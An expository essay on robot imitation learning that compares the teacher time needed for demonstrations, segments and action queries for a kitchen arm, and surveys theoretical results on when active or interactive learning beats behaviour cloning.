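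The state has to be the same in every respect that affects the rest of the movement. If the arm may hold the mug by the handle or the rim, and each grip requires a different way of putting it down, the robot may need two segments for every destination, which brings the total to 10 + 20 = 30. With nine such grips it would need 10 + 90 = 100, and the saving would disappear. As on AALT's map, every extra segment in a route also adds a chance of failure.

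Action queries instead save work by letting the robot ask only about the steps it is unsure of. If it can already handle 95 of the 100 steps, five answers may replace a whole demonstration. But the robot has to be right about where it needs help. If it gets 1% of the steps it doesn't ask about wrong, only 38% of its runs will get through those 95 steps without a mistake.

### Prices in teacher time

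To compare these methods, suppose the robot has to learn all 100 pairs of starts and destinations. A whole demonstration takes 30 seconds, a segment 15 and an action answer 10, including the time to look at the scene. Preparation takes another 20 seconds if the teacher has to arrange a situation the robot requested, or 5 if the teacher accepts whatever pair comes up.

| What the teacher provides | Answers | Steps shown or labelled | Total time | Total time if requested situations take 3 minutes to arrange |
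|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations of random pairs | 519 | 51,900 | 303 min | 303 min |
| Whole demonstrations of chosen pairs | 100 | 10,000 | 83 min | 350 min |
| Segments through a shared state | 20 | 1,000 | 12 min | 65 min |
| Five action answers for each chosen pair | 500 | 500 | 117 min | 383 min |

Action queries need the fewest labelled steps but take longer than whole demonstrations of the same pairs. They would save time only if each answer took less than 6 seconds. Simon's teachers answered label queries faster than that, but they first had to wait much longer for the robot to ask. The comparison also favours action queries because it leaves out the earlier teaching that got the robot through the other 95 steps.

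When each requested situation takes three minutes to arrange, random demonstrations take less time overall than chosen ones. The break-even point is about two and a half minutes, or just under a minute if 90 pairs are enough. Arranging a scene could plausibly take this long for a robot that clears the table after dinner, because someone has to lay a table and dirty the plates, whereas a random scene is available every evening.

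### When earlier answers should guide the next query

So far, the cells have been separate, but a real robot can often infer something about one situation from neighbouring ones. In *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, Castro, Willett and Nowak (2005) worked out when choosing each sample based on earlier answers helps in such cases. Their learner estimates an unknown function of $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, aiming for a small average squared error over all inputs. Each answer is the function's value plus independent Gaussian noise.

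They call a learner passive if its sample locations do not depend on the answers. By this definition, a learner that samples an evenly spaced grid is passive even if it chose the grid itself, and a robot that works through a fixed list of 100 contexts is passive too. Their results concern only the further gain from adapting to the answers.

For uniformly smooth functions there is no such gain in the rate. If $\alpha$ measures the smoothness, the worst-case error after $n$ samples shrinks no faster than

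$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$$

whether or not the learner adapts. The picture changes for functions that are constant except for jumps along a boundary. The best passive rate is then about $n^{-1/d}$, and no active learner can beat $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ for $d \geq 2$.

These rates determine how many times more samples a learner needs to cut its squared error to a tenth. The figures below ignore logarithmic factors and use $\alpha = 2$, which roughly means that the slope changes gradually.

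| Function | Inputs | Passive | Active, at the best possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 2 | 32 times | 32 times |
| Smooth | 14 | 32,000 times | 32,000 times |
| Constant with sharp jumps | 2 | 100 times | 10 times |
| Constant with sharp jumps | 14 | $10^{14}$ times | $10^{13}$ times |

Adapting to the answers effectively removes at most one dimension. Switching from movements to outcomes removes 12, even before the robot applies any selection rule. A robot that learns the result of every possible movement has 14 inputs, while one that learns a movement for each point on the counter has two. This comparison assumes that the teacher's movements are a consistent function of the outcome, which would not hold if the teacher alternated between two ways of carrying the mug.

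Robot tasks can contain both kinds of function. The path to a mug probably changes smoothly as the mug moves a few centimetres, but the switch from an overhead grasp to a side grasp is a jump, as is the edge of an area that an obstacle makes unreachable. Castro and colleagues' practical method for such cases spreads half the samples evenly to get a rough picture, then places the other half near the apparent boundary. For two inputs, this method needs about 32 times as many samples to cut the error to a tenth, and repeating the refinement brings the rate closer to the best possible one. The guarantee holds only if the boundary has no sharp cusps and the first stage finds every part of it, because the second stage samples only near the parts already found.

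The case for adapting is stronger when the answers are categories, such as "push left" or "push right", and no available rule predicts them perfectly. In *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better than Passive Learning*, Hanneke (2025) proved that the leading term in the number of labels needed is then always smaller for the best active learner than for a passive one. Earlier general results showed an improvement only in restricted cases. The active learner's leading term is smaller by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best available rule, so halving that rate from 8% to 4% doubles the relative advantage. The leading term dominates only when the learner wants to get very close to the best rule, so the theorem does not guarantee an advantage in the first few dozen questions. Applying the theorem to imitation also raises the problem that Judah and colleagues identified, because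 the learner has no ready supply of the states its teacher would visit.

A learner that meets states one at a time can only choose whether to ask about each one. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) bounds the number of queries in this setting partly by the *eluder dimension*, which is roughly the length of the longest sequence of states where each answer can still surprise a learner that knows all the earlier ones. If this dimension is large, the learner may need many queries even though it performs well in the end.

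In *Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits*, Brunskill, Karmarkar and Li (2026) studied a learner that chooses both a context and an action, then observes a noisy reward, as in a trial that recruits particular patients to test doses of a drug. They assume that the average reward is a linear function of $d$ known features and that the learner knows at least approximately how often each context will occur in use. In favourable problems, choosing contexts improves the bound on lost reward by a factor of up to $\sqrt d$. Because that bound shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the same accuracy may need up to $d$ times fewer samples. In the worst case there is no improvement. These factors don't apply to robots that request demonstrations, because a demonstration reveals a good action instead of a reward. But the gain comes from a few contexts being much more informative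 than the rest, which is probably true of demonstrations too.

### When whole demonstrations are as good as questions

Another branch of theory asks whether labels along the learner's own runs are better than ordinary demonstrations. As mentioned earlier, Foster and colleagues found that cloning with the logarithmic loss can already match interactive learning. With $n$ demonstrations, the learner's expected reward falls short of the teacher's by at most

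$$\frac{8R\log(2B/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $R$ is the largest possible total reward in a run and $B$ is the number of candidate policies. As before, the teacher has to be deterministic and its policy must be among the candidates. If every step has its own rule, $\log B$ grows with the number of steps, and interaction can then help when mistakes are easy to correct.

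Foster and colleagues also built a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which no learner, interactive or not, can guarantee a shortfall below a constant times $T/n$ for runs of $T$ steps. Questions become far more valuable when they add a state that the teacher never visits, but where its answer would reveal which policy it follows. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the right policy in a few episodes, however long the task is. Demonstrations never show this state, and DAgger does not seek it out. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it suggests that learners should choose states for what the answer would reveal, rather than just ask about whatever states they encounter.

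The comparison also depends on what counts as one unit of teaching. Foster and colleagues count whole runs, so an interactive learner pays for a label at every step even if it needs only one. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labelled states instead. One step of an ordinary demonstration costs 1 and an answer to an action query costs $C$. With a budget of $K$, their bounds on the shortfall are, up to constants,

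$$\frac{R\,T\log B}{K}\ \text{ for cloning}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{C\,u\,T\log B}{K}\ \text{ for action queries},$$

where $u$, as in DAgger's bound, is the most that one wrong action can cost. Action queries therefore have the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/u$. Li and Zhang assume a deterministic teacher whose policy is among the candidates, and a finite set of actions.

For the kitchen arm, suppose each of the 100 steps can earn one point and a mistake loses at most five, so $R/u$ is 20. An ordinary demonstration takes 35 seconds including preparation, or 0.35 seconds per step. An action answer then has an advantage only if it takes less than about 7 seconds, so the 10-second answers in the table are too slow. The actual time per answer would be even longer, because Li and Zhang's algorithm asks about only one state in each run and doesn't count the time spent on the runs.

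In experiments with four simulated walking and running robots, asking about single states often used half as many labels as cloning and performed as well or better. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks. These robots have continuous actions, which the theorem does not cover.

Combining demonstrations and questions can also work better than using either alone. In one of Li and Zhang's examples, the teacher walks along a cliff edge and occasionally steps onto a safe slope. A learner that strays on the slope ends up in a rest area that the teacher never enters, so demonstrations don't show it how to leave. A learner that only asks questions keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the path. Demonstrations can teach the learner the path, and a few questions can then teach it how to leave the rest area. With $S$ states, the combination needs on the order of $S$ labelled steps,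 while either method alone needs at least on the order of $T \times S$.

Li and Zhang note that giving a short corrective demonstration may take less effort than answering separately for each of its states. Their measure of effort doesn't account for this, so the theorem may understate the value of continuation queries.

### Limited learners and careless teachers

Foster's result assumes that the learner can represent the teacher's policy. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, tested how much this assumption matters for language models. They improved a model with reinforcement learning, then trained the original model to imitate the improved one. Both had the same architecture, so the student could represent the teacher's policy. Training on the teacher's written answers was enough for the student to match the teacher on number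 puzzles and mathematics problems, and feedback on the student's own answers did not further improve accuracy or speed. When the written answers came from a much stronger model, the student fell well short of its teacher.

They also proved that such a mismatch can make passive learning fail even in tasks with a single decision, where errors can't accumulate, because the teacher may rarely demonstrate a solution the student can learn. For example, a skilled cook might almost always move the mug with a flick of the wrist that the kitchen arm can't reproduce, and seldom show the plain grip that it could. In their analysis, interaction helps if the teacher's judgement of the student's attempts agrees with the true reward, or departs from it only in ways the student can't exploit. They assume a teacher that reports the exact probability it would give each attempt, which a person can't do.

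A learner may not need to represent the teacher's policy. Suppose the cook chooses among ten equally good grips according to a complicated habit. The habit is hard to learn, but the value of each grip is simple because they all work. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that only has to represent these values, meaning the total reward to expect if the teacher takes over after a given action. The algorithm never observes the rewards, but queries the teacher along its own runs. The paper proves that, in general, no passive method can succeed by representing only these values without stronger assumptions. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm's advantage over cloning and DAgger was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the teacher's. The algorithm's theoretical guarantee requires a finite set of actions and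 a finite set of candidate value functions that includes the teacher's. Its bound on the number of queries grows with the fifth power of the number of steps, so it can't be used to estimate how many questions a robot would actually need.

Interaction can also be valuable when the teacher is careless. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, consider a teacher who follows a good policy but slips at random with probability $\eta$ at each step. The learner wants to do as well as the good policy without the slips. In the worst case, a single slip changes the rest of the run, so only a perfect demonstration shows the later states correctly. With a slip rate of 5% and $T = 100$ steps, only about one demonstration in 170 is perfect. The number of demonstrations a passive learner needs therefore grows as $(1-\eta)^{-(T+2)}$, which is about 190 here and about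 8 billion with a slip rate of 20%.

An interactive learner can reach the later states through its own runs and ask the teacher what to do there. If it knows the rate and pattern of the slips, the number of runs it needs grows at most with the square of the number of steps. If the good policy is deterministic, the learner doesn't need to know these, and the number of runs need not grow with the number of steps, provided that slips are neither too frequent nor too concentrated on one wrong action.

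### Continuous movements

Most of these guarantees for imitation assume a finite set of actions, but the kitchen arm's motor commands can take any value within a range. A learner can often reproduce a choice between "left" and "right" exactly, but not a continuous motor command. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that the resulting errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If the learner's policy is smooth and deterministic and the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics, this can happen even when the teacher also acts smoothly and deterministically and the physical system damps small disturbances. If the system can amplify disturbances, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid this growth on some problems.

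This seems to favour queries along the robot's own runs, but passive methods can help too. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out and the teacher's behaviour stabilises the system. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues analysed two ways to limit the errors. One is to add small disturbances to some demonstrations, so the teacher also shows how to correct them. The other is to have the robot carry out several predicted actions in a row before it looks again, which works if the system is stable without constant corrections.

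A robot that sets all 14 parameters at once is the extreme case of this second approach and avoids step-by-step drift altogether. It gains little from asking about single steps, and the number of demonstrations it needs depends on how many contexts and outcomes they have to cover.
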